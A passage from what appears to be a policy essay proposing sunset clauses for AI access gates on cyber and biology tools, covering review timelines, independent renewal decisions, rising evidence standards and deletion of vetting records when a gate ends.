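A gate without an expiry date tends to stay in place because someone has to decide to remove it. The US Food and Drug Administration dropped the pregnancy-risk programme for endothelin receptor antagonists only after two decades of data on pregnancies. An AI gate kept for that long would far outlast the need for it.

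The provider, or the government if it ordered the gate, should announce an end date at the start. For cyber tools, a review after three months and expiry after six would fit Epoch AI's estimate. The gate would lapse on that date unless the gatekeeper published its measurements and made a new case for keeping it. Someone who didn't design the gate should decide whether to renew it, because the designers will find it hard to admit that it has stopped working. If ungated models do well in the monthly test, the decision should come sooner.

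Automatic expiry would be reckless for some biology tools, because a capability that could help start an epidemic might become public just because the reviewers were late. For those tools, the gatekeeper could be allowed up to two 30-day extensions, each with a public explanation, before it had to make a full decision. Raschka's and Epoch AI's estimates don't cover biology specifically, so the length of the first term would have to be based on the provider's own tests.

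Renewal can become a formality, with the same reasons copied out every six months. Requiring new evidence and raising the standard at each renewal both help. The first renewal might require showing only that the risk is plausible and that no ungated substitute is available. The third should require some evidence that the gate has prevented harm, except where a single failure would be catastrophic.

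When ending a gate, the provider should delete the identity documents and logs it collected only for vetting, except records still needed for an investigation. If the gate is ending because free models have caught up, the provider should also warn the owners of vulnerable systems some weeks beforehand, since attackers may already have the capabilities it restricted.
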